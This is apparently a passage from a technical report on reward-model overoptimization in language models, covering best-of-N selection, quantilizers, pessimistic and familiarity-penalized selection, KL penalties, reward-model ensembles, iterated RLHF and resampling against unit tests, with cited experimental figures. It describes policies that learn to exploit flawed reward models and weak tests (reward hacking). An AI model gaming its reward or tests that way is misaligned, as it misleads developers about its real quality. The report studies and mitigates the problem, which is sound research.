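They measure the reward model by its pairwise error, the probability that it ranks two random answers from the base model differently from their true values, with ties counted as half. They measure success by the win rate, the probability that the returned answer is truly better than a fresh random answer from the base model. Both measures resemble common practice, since developers usually train reward models on comparisons between pairs of answers and often judge chat models by how frequently people or other models prefer their answers.

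With regret now meaning lost win rate, Sriraman and Block show that for any number M it is at most a constant times

(M + N) × pairwise error + excess(M) + exp(−N/M).

Excess(M) is the part of the comparator's probability that lies above M times the base probability. A comparator that draws at random from the best 1 percent of answers has a density ratio of 100, so its excess is zero at M = 100 and one half at M = 50. The last term is the loss from taking too few draws to imitate a comparator with density ratios up to M.

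Choosing N = M × ln(1/pairwise error) makes the last term equal to the pairwise error. The limit is then roughly

M × pairwise error × ln(1/pairwise error) + excess(M).

Sriraman and Block also prove that, in the worst case, no method that samples and scores answers can have a regret much below the smallest value of M × pairwise error + excess(M). The two expressions differ only by the logarithmic factor, so best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to that factor. It can be large enough to matter, since it is 6.9 for a pairwise error of one in a thousand.

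The two papers reach different conclusions because their measures weight rare answers differently. Huang and colleagues obtain their worst cases from answers that the base model very rarely produces but that strongly affect the average true value. Such answers have little effect on a win rate, since beating a random answer counts as one win however large the margin. Sriraman and Block point out that a small pairwise error does not guarantee a good average true value. Their result suits tasks such as creative writing, where people mostly care which of two answers is better. It is much less reassuring where a single answer could do great damage, because a disastrous answer and a slightly disappointing one count as the same loss.

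Developers often measure win rates against a strong outside model instead of the base model. The limits then include an extra factor, the largest ratio, over all answers, of the outside model's probability of giving an answer to the base model's. This factor could be very large if the outside model often gives answers that the base model almost never writes.

A large N can still ruin the result, because N × pairwise error grows without limit. Suppose the 5 percent of answers that the reward model in the table overrates are truly the worst ones, and no two answers are equally good. The model then ranks a pair wrongly only if exactly one answer is overrated, so it ranks 90.5 percent of random pairs correctly. Best-of-4 beats a random answer 66 percent of the time, but best-of-20 does so only 36 percent of the time and best-of-100 only 5 percent.

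An operator could stop at the best N if they knew it, but finding it requires knowing the true value of some selected answers. Huang and colleagues note that it may be impossible in practice to know the N at which harm begins, especially for each individual prompt. The remedies below instead try to make extra draws harmless.

### Drawing at random from the top scores

The simplest remedy is to stop insisting on the single highest score. Sriraman and Block propose drawing N answers, keeping the top N/M of them by score, and returning one of those at random. With many draws, this amounts to sampling from the top 1/M of the base distribution, so the density ratio is close to M on the answers it can return and 0 on the rest. Their limit on the regret is a constant times

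excess(M) + M × pairwise error + 1/N.

No term in this expression grows with N. Drawing more samples only makes the sample's top fraction match the true top fraction more closely, and the operator sets the selection strength separately through M.

This is a sampled version of the quantilizer that Jessica Taylor proposed a decade earlier, with the language model as the base distribution and the reward model's score in place of expected utility. An output is at most 1/q times as likely under a quantilizer that keeps the top fraction q as it is under the base distribution. Taylor's guarantee therefore follows from the first limit at the start of the report, with 1/q as the largest density ratio. It applies to any nonnegative loss, including one nobody has thought to measure.

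According to MIRI's summary of Taylor's paper, quantilization is also optimal among strategies with the same guarantee. Any other selection rule whose density ratio never exceeds 1/q can raise its average score by moving probability from lower-scoring answers to higher-scoring ones, until the top fraction q has all the probability. Sriraman and Block derive the same rule as the best trade-off between a high average score and a penalty on any probability above M times the base level.

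The table shows results for the reward model that overrates 5 percent of answers, assuming many draws. The last column gives the average percentile the returned answer would have if the reward model were perfect.

| Answers kept | Density ratio on kept answers | Returns a good answer | Average percentile with a perfect reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 50% | 50 |
| Top half | 2 | 90% | 75 |
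| Top quarter | 4 | 80% | 87.5 |
| Top tenth | 10 | 50% | 95 |
| Top twentieth | 20 | 0% | 97.5 |

Keeping the top half returns a good answer 90 percent of the time, while best-of-N never does better than 77 percent. But the rule is no safer than best-of-N if the operator keeps only a very small fraction, because the answers in the top twentieth are all overrated.

The last column shows the loss in attainable quality. Even with a perfect reward model and unlimited draws, random choice from the top can't achieve a win rate above 1 − 1/(2M), while best-of-N reaches N/(N + 1), which approaches 1 as N grows. For a given average percentile, though, random choice from the top needs a smaller largest density ratio. A draw from the top tenth and best-of-19 both reach the 95th percentile on average, but their largest density ratios are 10 and 19. Sriraman and Block still expect ordinary best-of-N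 to remain the usual choice where operators don't need performance to hold up as N grows, since M needs tuning just as N does.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies a similar rule to an agent that observes false rewards in a few states of its environment. The agent picks at random among all states whose observed reward is above a threshold. If at least a tenth of the states pass the threshold and one state in a thousand is corrupt, at most 1 percent of the states that pass are corrupt. The paper proves that this agent's average regret is close to zero when corrupt states are rare, under conditions in which the ordinary agents in the paper can miss almost all of the available reward.

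The guarantee depends on how rarely the base distribution produces disastrous answers. If a model writes a disastrous answer once in a million attempts, a random draw from its top 1 percent of answers may be disastrous once in 10,000. According to MIRI's summary, quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games. One reason is that density ratios multiply. A system that makes five choices in a row, each from the top tenth, can make a particular sequence up to 100,000 times as likely as it is under the base distribution.

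### Weighting answers by their scores

The top-fraction rule treats an answer just above its cutoff like the very best one. The method that Huang and colleagues propose, inference-time pessimism, instead uses the density ratio

w(y) = max(0, (score of y − λ) / β).

Answers that score below the cutoff λ never appear, and above it the ratio rises in proportion to the score. The operator chooses β, and the algorithm sets λ so that the probabilities sum to 1. A larger β makes the selection milder.

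This formula gives the highest average score after subtracting β times the chi-squared divergence, which Huang and colleagues define as (coverage − 1)/2, using the selected distribution's coverage. The penalty makes the method pessimistic. The selected error can be as large as √(coverage × ε²), so a distribution with higher coverage needs a higher average score to offset the extra error it might bring.

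For example, if scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β is 0.02, then λ is 0.8. Only the top fifth of answers can appear, and the highest-scoring one is 10 times as likely as under the base model. The returned answers have an average score of 0.933 and a coverage of 6.7. A random draw from the top 15 percent has the same coverage but a lower average score, 0.925. A random draw from the top tenth has the same largest density ratio, 10, and a higher average score, 0.95. The first rule gives the highest average score for a given coverage, while drawing at random from a top fraction gives the highest average score for a given largest density ratio.

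In practice the algorithm draws N answers to estimate λ. It then goes through a set of answers and accepts each with a probability proportional to its w, until it accepts one. For a comparator with coverage C, its regret is at most a constant times

√(C × ε²) + β × C + ε²/β.

The term β × C is the value lost by not favouring the best answers more strongly. The term ε²/β is the loss from trusting the reward model too much. When β = ε/√C, both terms equal √(C × ε²), which matches the smallest regret that any method can guarantee. The limit holds for every sufficiently large N, so extra draws can't push performance below it, although performance that starts better than the limit may still decline towards it.

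To choose this β, the operator needs to know C and ε, which is rarely possible, so in practice they have to tune it. In the GSM8K experiment with Phi-3-Mini, the pessimistic method prevented a loss with the weakest reward model and made little difference with the other three. With the weakest, it turned the 5.6 percent loss into a gain of 0.9 percent, which is within the margin of error of no change. With the others, it gained 5.6, 12.0 and 12.4 percent, against 4.1, 12.1 and 13.1 percent for best-of-N. The pessimistic method had an advantage in this comparison, because Huang and colleagues tuned β but fixed N at 8,192. For win rates, Sriraman and Block prove that the pessimistic method's regret can be larger than that of the top-fraction rule by any factor, even with the best β.

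A third option, soft best-of-N, draws N answers and returns one with probability proportional to exp(b × score). Setting b = 0 gives an ordinary answer from the base model, and a very large b gives ordinary best-of-N. Aminian and colleagues find that this smoothing reduces overoptimization, especially when the reward model is poor. But its guarantee is weaker than those of the other two remedies. As N grows, the density ratio of the highest-scoring answers can become exponentially large in b, and Huang and colleagues note that exponential weighting can miss the optimal regret whatever the value of b. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* also finds that choosing actions with exponential weights does not give protection comparable to that of its threshold rule.

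*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft selection on models that turn camera images and instructions into robot actions. With 75 candidate actions, no single setting was best for both safety and task success under every type of scoring error. The paper describes the improvement from soft selection as modest.

### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

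The methods so far limit how strongly selection can favour any answer, whether or not the reward model is likely to misjudge it. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) argue in *From Curiosity to Caution* that this is too conservative because it also holds back good answers that are slightly unusual. Their method, caution, lowers the scores of individual answers that look unfamiliar.

One method trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of an answer, using ordinary answers from the language model as training data. The network predicts well for similar answers and poorly for unusual ones, so a large prediction error suggests that the reward model's score may be unreliable. The system subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward model's score and returns the answer with the highest result. The extra computation is of the same order as running the reward model.

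Yu and colleagues tested caution with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the OASST reward model, for N from 1 to 512. They trained the small network only on GSM8K problems and also tested it on MATH-500, which has harder maths problems, and BigBench-Hard, which has difficult reasoning tasks. The table gives the highest accuracy at any N, then the accuracy at N = 512.

| Problems | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
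|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. The paper reports a gain of 15.5 percent over the reward model's final accuracy. That figure matches the ratio of 82.6 to 71.5, so it compares the best accuracy with the penalty to the accuracy at N = 512 without it. At N = 512, accuracy was 81.1 with the penalty and 71.5 without it, a gain of 13 percent. The paper also describes accuracy with the penalty as rising steadily with N, although its figures show a drop of 1.5 points from the peak by N = 512.

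On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer worked best. The reward model's preferences lowered accuracy there, and adding a penalty to its misleading score only partly corrected the problem. On GSM8K, giving the penalty 60 to 80 percent of the weight worked best, while a weight of 20 percent left accuracy at N = 512 almost as low as with no penalty.

The paper's examples suggest that the gain comes from favouring answers that look familiar. The reward model ranked a long, wrong answer to a word problem first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. For another problem, the penalty moved a short, correct answer in the requested format from 976th to first. Familiarity is a useful guide when most good answers look alike, as they do for school maths problems with a prescribed format. It would be a poor guide where the best answers are original,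 because the penalty lowers the scores of unusual answers whether they are mistakes or insights.

Making the small network larger helped it predict the reward model's representations but led to worse selections, because it then predicted those of unfamiliar answers well too and so failed to flag them. Yu and colleagues prove that caution improves on best-of-N, but only in a simplified linear setting with strong assumptions. The penalized score still has errors, and the system still returns whichever of the N answers scores highest on it. The density ratio can therefore still be as large as N, and a search with a larger N can still select answers that are both wrong and familiar.

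## Training a language model against a reward model

Best-of-N leaves the language model unchanged, so the operator pays for N draws on every prompt. Developers also use reward models earlier, to change the language model itself until a single draw scores well. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps:

1. The language model writes two answers to each of many prompts, and people mark the answer they prefer.
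2. Developers train a reward model on these comparisons.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), scores new answers with the reward model and adjusts the language model in small steps so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

Researchers use the term "policy" for the language model being trained. In the second step, they usually assume that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A)). This probability is 73 percent when A scores one point higher than B, and 95 percent when A scores three points higher.

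The third step usually maximizes

average score − β × KL divergence of the policy from the base model,

where the base model is the policy before this training and β sets the strength of the penalty. In the usual implementation, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, the score arrives at the end of the answer, but the penalty applies to each token. A token costs β times the difference between its log-probabilities under the policy and under the base model.

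### How far the policy moves

At the exact optimum of this objective, the density ratio of an answer y is

w(y) = exp(score of y / β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Best-of-N caps the density ratio at N whatever the scores are, but here it grows exponentially with the score. If the score is always 0 or 1, no output can become more than e^(1/β) times as likely, as *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) points out. That limit is about 22,000 at β = 0.1, and at β = 0.01 it has 44 digits.

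Suppose again that half of a model's answers are good, and that the reward model overrates 5 percent of the answers, all of them bad. It scores those answers 2, the good ones 1 and the remaining bad ones 0. The table shows the policy at the optimum.

| β | Overrated answers | Good answers | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 5% | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 17% | 62% | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 40% | 54% | 0.74 |
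| 0.25 | 84% | 15% | 2.19 |
| 0.1 | 99.95% | 0.05% | 2.99 |

As with best-of-N, optimizing weakly for high scores improves the policy, but optimizing too strongly ruins it. The density ratio in this example can't exceed 20, because the overrated answers make up a twentieth of the base distribution.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports training small policies to KL divergences above 200. A 200-token answer reaches a divergence of 200 if training makes each token about 2.7 times as likely on average. Best-of-N would need about e^201 draws to reach the same divergence. By Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule, estimating the reward model's error on such a policy from ordinary answers would take around 10^87 answers, so the only practical test is on the policy's own answers.

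The reward model is trained on comparisons between the base model's answers, so its training data has the same gap. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how strong optimization pushes a language model toward kinds of answers that these data barely cover, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

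### The gold-model experiment

Measuring the damage requires the true value of many answers at every stage of training, and human judgments on that scale are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of people. They used it to score 100,000 pairs of answers and labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the preferred one. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for validation. They then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each small model, by best-of-N or by PPO without a KL penalty, and scored the results with the gold model.

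The gold score rose and then fell, while the small reward model's score kept rising. Two simple formulas describe the gain in gold score in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence, and constants a and b, fitted separately to each method.

| | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in gold score | d × (a − b × d) | d × (a − b × ln d) |
| Distance d at the peak | a / 2b | e^(a/b − 1) |
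| Gain at the peak | a² / 4b | b × e^(a/b − 1) |
| KL divergence at which the gain is gone | 4 times that at the peak | 7.4 times that at the peak |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000. Their formula for reinforcement learning can't be right near the start of training, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried either extrapolated worse or needed another constant.

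Independent normal errors don't explain the decline, because with them the gold score would have kept rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, the failure of the reward model on answers unlike its training data, and they interpret b as a measure of that failure. This fits their finding that b falls smoothly as the reward model gets larger, but the curves alone can't rule out other causes, such as heavy-tailed errors.

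More training data also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Adding new comparisons helped much more than repeating old ones. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.686, compared with 0.693 for chance. Four passes over the same data gave 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

A larger, 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between the reward model's score and the gold score was also nearly the same, so the more capable policy did not exploit the reward model more than the smaller one did. Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes.

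Reinforcement learning increased KL divergence far more than best-of-N did for the same improvement. Some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting either score, so KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing the two methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the small reward model's score instead, the methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

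### The gold model's own mistakes

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten answers to choose from, a small reward model picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which had a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, it picked an answer about a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Most people would disagree with that ranking, but the experiment defines the gold score as the true value.

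The experiment therefore measures how far a small reward model departs from the large gold model. It doesn't measure how far the gold model departs from people's judgments, or how far people's labels depart from what they really want, as when labellers choose an answer that only looks right. The gold model and the small ones also share the GPT-3 architecture. Any mistake they share doesn't show up as overoptimization, so the harm in real training could be larger than these curves suggest. Gao and colleagues also warn against extrapolating the curves to models that can actively manipulate their evaluators.

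### Later measurements

The same pattern appears when developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard and found that the reinforcement learning formula also fitted these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline.

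Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true values of answers are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. Two limits then apply to the average gain in true value:

- A policy with KL divergence K can gain at most σ × √(2K). This follows from the Donsker–Varadhan inequality when true values are normal.
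- M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and reveal nothing about any others. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of roughly 2pM answers, which gains at most σ × √(2 × ln(1 + 2pM)).

The smaller of the two limits applies, and Aouad and colleagues construct cases that come within a constant factor of it. If p is 1, the second limit is 3.8σ for 600 comparisons and 5.2σ for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by only 37 percent. The KL divergence worth using also grows only with the logarithm of M.

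Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. The highest gold score closely followed √(ln M), but ln M fitted almost as well overall and slightly better in two of the ten settings, so the diminishing returns are clear but the exact formula is less certain. They trained no policy and only selected or reweighted at most 8,192 sampled answers per prompt, so their KL divergences could not exceed about 9, far below what training can reach.

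### KL penalties in practice

In the gold-model experiment, the KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, and the penalty only made that score settle sooner. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the small reward model's score without measurably raising the gold score. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

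A strong enough penalty can still prevent the decline by keeping the policy close to the base model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the gold-model design with open models and made a quarter of the labels wrong to imitate disagreement among people. With a single reward model, a penalty weight of 0.2 eliminated overoptimization but left the policy considerably worse than it could have been.

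*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the penalty on newer models by training Llama-3.1-8B against a judge based on Qwen3-14B, with penalty weights from 0 to 0.1. The larger model gpt-oss-120b served as the gold standard. Every weight led to similar reward hacking, in which the outputs scored high with the training judge but were not correspondingly good.

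The penalty limits the distance, but within that distance training still maximizes the same flawed score, as *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues. The paper also notes that some recent large-scale training runs for reasoning drop the penalty. At least one of those runs used rule-based rewards, so its success provides little evidence about learned reward models.

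Developers can also change the model from which the penalty measures the policy's distance. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) periodically replaced the base model in the penalty with the current policy. In a summarization task with a 1-billion-parameter policy, this gave higher gold scores than a fixed penalty or one that weakened over time. According to the paper, this works because each reset keeps the policy near a region where the reward model has so far worked well.

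### Averaging several reward models

Using several reward models improves the score itself. Coste and colleagues trained five on the same data, using different random seeds to set the scoring layer's initial weights and the order of the examples. They combined the scores by taking the mean, by taking the lowest, or by subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. The table applies these methods to three hypothetical answers, with a multiple of 0.5.

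| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worthless, overrated by one model | 0, 0, 0, 0, 5 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Fairly good, scored correctly by all | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Worthless, overrated by all | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Taking the mean reduces a single model's mistake to a fifth of its size, but a large enough mistake can still put the wrong answer first. The other two rules rank the fairly good answer above the first worthless one, but none of the three helps with the last answer.

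In best-of-N selection from up to 12,500 answers, all three rules improved the final gold score by up to about 30 percent over a single reward model, and by up to about 75 percent when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Among the three, the gold score declined only under the mean rule with noisy labels. In PPO training, the lowest-score and variance rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01, a twentieth of the penalty required with a single reward model, stopped the decline without noticeably reducing performance.

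*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a default weight for the variance. If the uncertainty about the reward is normally distributed, the score to maximize is the mean minus (variance / 2β), where β is the weight of the KL penalty. The developer then doesn't have to tune the variance's weight separately, but the variance still captures only the uncertainty that shows up as disagreement among the ensemble's models.

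An average helps to the extent that its members make different errors. If each of J reward models has an error variance of σ² and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the error variance of the mean is

σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J).

The mean is thus as accurate as that of J / (1 + (J − 1) × ρ) independent models.

| Correlation between errors | Five models are worth | Any number of models is worth at most |
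|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | No limit |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.09 | 1.11 |

Reward models that start from the same pretrained model and learn from the same comparisons probably share many errors. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal et al., 2023) compared ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Both kinds outperformed a single reward model, and the separately pretrained ensembles generalized better. Even those ensembles did not prevent some forms of reward hacking, because all their members had similar error patterns.

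### A guarantee for finite search

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, published in August, work out what this means for selection. Suppose each model's error on an answer is the sum of a shared part and an independent part of its own. Then

variance of the mean's error = variance of the shared part + (variance of the own parts)/J,

average disagreement = (J − 1)/J × (variance of the own parts),

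where disagreement is the variance of the J scores for one answer. The shared part is absent from the second equation, so models can agree closely on an answer that they all overrate.

More data of the same kind won't reveal an error that all the reward models share. If every model overrates long answers by one point, the models give the same scores that accurate models would give if long answers really were one point better. Telling the two cases apart requires outside evidence of the answers' true value.

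The guarantee covers a search that draws K answers and returns the one with the highest mean score. If v bounds the spread of the mean's error, then

average overestimate of the returned answer ≤ offset + √(2 × v × ln K),

average loss against the best of the K answers ≤ 2 × √(2 × v × ln K).

The offset is the average amount by which the ensemble overrates all answers to the prompt. It doesn't affect the second limit, because it doesn't change the order of the answers. For normal errors, v is the variance of the mean's error.

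Both limits grow slowly with K, but adding models stops lowering v once most of the remaining error is common to all of them. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of models only halves v, and squaring K cancels that improvement. Searching 1,000 answers with an infinite ensemble therefore has about the same limit as searching 32 with a single model.

The guarantee assumes that the errors have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v, and that the K answers come from the distribution on which v holds. Afrin and Shihab extend it to a search that adapts to earlier scores, but only if the same bound on the errors holds at every step, whatever the search has already found. Training a policy can break this condition by moving it towards answers that the ensemble overrates. Afrin and Shihab state that the result doesn't cover a policy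 and evaluator that change together.

Estimating v is also hard. If a developer uses a stronger model as the measure of true value, that model's random errors look exactly like an error shared by the whole ensemble. Using two reference models with unrelated errors would remove the problem, but it is difficult to ensure that their errors are unrelated.

Afrin and Shihab used five reward models to choose among 32 answers that a very small language model gave to each of 120 elementary maths problems. Choosing by the mean of the five scores gave a correct answer on 10 percent of the problems, against 7.5 percent for the best single model, a difference within the margin of error. Choosing a correct answer whenever there was one would have reached 36.7 percent. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores was clearly better than the mean at choosing correct answers. In another test,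 four models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones.

A version of the guarantee that used an estimate of v was useless on this task, because the estimate was based on 80 pairs of answers and would have needed about 100,000. Averaging helped only modestly in these tests, and the language models were much weaker than current ones.

### Refreshing the reward model

The models in an ensemble are still trained on the base model's answers. Developers can instead collect new comparisons on the current policy's answers, train a new reward model on them and continue optimizing the policy against it. This brings the reward model's training data closer to the outputs it scores, so the density ratio between the two starts again near 1.

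Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k and the constants stay the same, the total gain is

d × (a − b × ln d + b × ln k),

which is b × d × ln k more than one round over the whole distance would give. Taken literally, this means that k rounds can reach k times the peak gain of one round. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail for large k, and they had not tested its assumptions.

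Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds with a policy of 410 million parameters, reward models of 70 or 160 million and a gold model of 7 billion. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 prompts. In the first round, the gold score fell below its starting level once the KL divergence exceeded about 200. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive at that divergence, and the gap between it and the reward model's score had shrunk. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained in the fourth.

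Pooling the comparisons from all rounds gave the highest gold scores. Part of that advantage comes from having more data, but the reward models also clearly improved when Wolf and colleagues kept the amount of data constant, so using fresh comparisons also helps. Averaging the reward models from different rounds did little better than using the newest one, although these ensembles were more competitive when the reward models were larger.

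Results also depended on where each round started, and restarting from the base model was the most reliable choice. When each round continued from the previous policy, the policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Its answers had become less varied, so they provided little useful data for training the new reward model. Gao and colleagues' formula assumes that the effects of successive rounds add up, but in this experiment they could add up only when each round continued from the previous policy, and those runs failed.

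The gold model labelled the new comparisons as reliably as the old ones. Human labellers may be less reliable on the new ones, because they will also see the convincing mistakes that the policy has learned to produce. Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other can end up sharing blind spots. The gold-model design can't detect this, because it treats the gold model's scores as the true value even where the gold model has a blind spot.

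## Checking answers with tests and verifier models

Some evaluators are checkers, which judge an answer right or wrong instead of giving it a graded score. For example, a test suite runs a program on sample inputs, and an answer-matching model compares a final answer with a known solution. The simplest way to use a checker is to sample answers from a language model (the solver) until the checker accepts one.

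### The accepted-answer formula

For a single question, let p be the solver's chance of giving a correct answer on each attempt, a the chance that the checker accepts a correct answer, and b the chance that it accepts a wrong one. An attempt produces a correct accepted answer with probability a × p and a wrong accepted answer with probability b × (1 − p). After a rejection the solver simply tries again with the same probabilities, so

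accuracy of the accepted answer = a × p / (a × p + b × (1 − p)).

This formula doesn't depend on the number of attempts. More attempts make the checker more likely to accept something, but the share of accepted answers that are correct stays the same. The table applies the formula to a checker that is right 95 percent of the time on good and bad answers alike, so a is 0.95 and b is 0.05.

| Solver's accuracy on one attempt | Average attempts until the checker accepts | Accuracy of the accepted answer |
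|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 95% |
| 20% | 4.3 | 83% |
| 5% | 10.5 | 50% |
| 1% | 17 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 20 | 2% |

If the solver is right 1 percent of the time, 10,000 attempts contain 100 correct answers and 9,900 wrong ones. The checker accepts 95 of the correct answers and 495 of the wrong ones, so only 16 percent of what it accepts is correct. The solver produces so many wrong answers that the 5 percent the checker accepts outnumber the correct ones. This happens even though nobody is trying to deceive the checker and it judges this solver's answers as well as anyone else's.

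This selection is mild compared with best-of-N with graded scores. The accepted answers are 17 times as likely as they were under the base distribution, and that ratio doesn't grow with the budget. But with an average error of 5 percent, the first limit at the start of the report allows an error of up to 85 percent on the selected answers at that ratio, and the actual error is 84 percent.

Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by a/b, which is 19 for this checker. A second checker of the same quality with independent errors would multiply the odds by 19 again, raising the accuracy of the 1 percent solver's accepted answers from 16 to 78 percent. As with an ensemble of reward models, the gain is smaller if the two checkers share errors.

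If b is zero, every accepted answer is correct, however weak the solver is. Formal proof checkers come close to this. If such a checker rejects some correct answers, the solver just needs more attempts, as long as the checker accepts at least one correct answer that the solver can produce.

### Resampling programs until they pass

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this effect on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python problems with a few tests for each. They used these tests as the checker and treated a program as correct if it also passed the much larger test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+. One problem asks for the positive numbers in a list. A model's program also cut off everything after the decimal point, but it passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

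Weaker models had a higher share of wrong programs among those accepted, and the relationship was close to linear across models from several developers. For many of the weaker models, accepted programs were correct less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, a stronger model, so no amount of resampling could bring those models up to GPT-4o's level.

Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the problems less well and so write fragile programs that happen to pass. The accepted-answer formula predicts a similar pattern without this assumption. Even if the tests accepted the same share of every model's wrong programs, a weaker model would write more wrong programs for each correct one, so a larger share of its accepted programs would be wrong. The result therefore shows a limit on what resampling can achieve, but it is weak evidence that weaker models make mistakes that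 are harder to catch.

Most of the effect came from problems with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval problems in the analysis, and on 128 of the 321 MBPP problems, fewer than 90 percent of the accepted programs were correct. Tests in newer benchmarks have similar gaps. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit by Rajan, which found that the tests for 28.5 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, accept an incorrect repair.

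### The best number of attempts

The accepted-answer formula applies to one question at a time. Across questions of mixed difficulty, later attempts produce less accurate answers than earlier ones, because the checker accepts an answer to each easy question within a few attempts and the remaining questions are mostly hard.

Stroebl and colleagues describe this with a simple model, using values measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. Easy problems make up 58 percent of the total, and the solver writes a correct program 87 percent of the time on these and 13 percent of the time on the hard ones. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. The table shows the results if a correct program is worth 1 and computation is free.

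| Attempts allowed | Correct among programs accepted on the last attempt | Average value if a wrong program costs nothing | Average value if it costs 1 | Average value if it costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 58% | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 42% | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 38% | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| No limit | Approaches 37% | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.15 |

When a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, it is best to stop after two attempts. If it does twice as much harm, it is best to stop after one, and if it does more than about five times as much, it is best not to use the solver at all. Further attempts are always worthwhile only if the harm is less than about 0.6 times the benefit of a correct program, because even the hard problems then have a positive expected value.

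The measured curves had a similar shape. Stroebl and colleagues drew 200 programs for each HumanEval problem and simulated different limits on the number of attempts. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best limit was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. At smaller penalties, the best limit varied more between models. For the Code Llama models and Cohere's Command models, the share of wrong programs rose slowly with the number of attempts, so the best limit was much higher. The paper does not explain this difference.

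People wrote the tests used in these experiments. In ordinary use, a language model would often have to write the tests as well as the solutions, and its tests might leave out the same cases that the solver overlooks. Stroebl and colleagues leave open whether this happens.

### Checking unfinished answers

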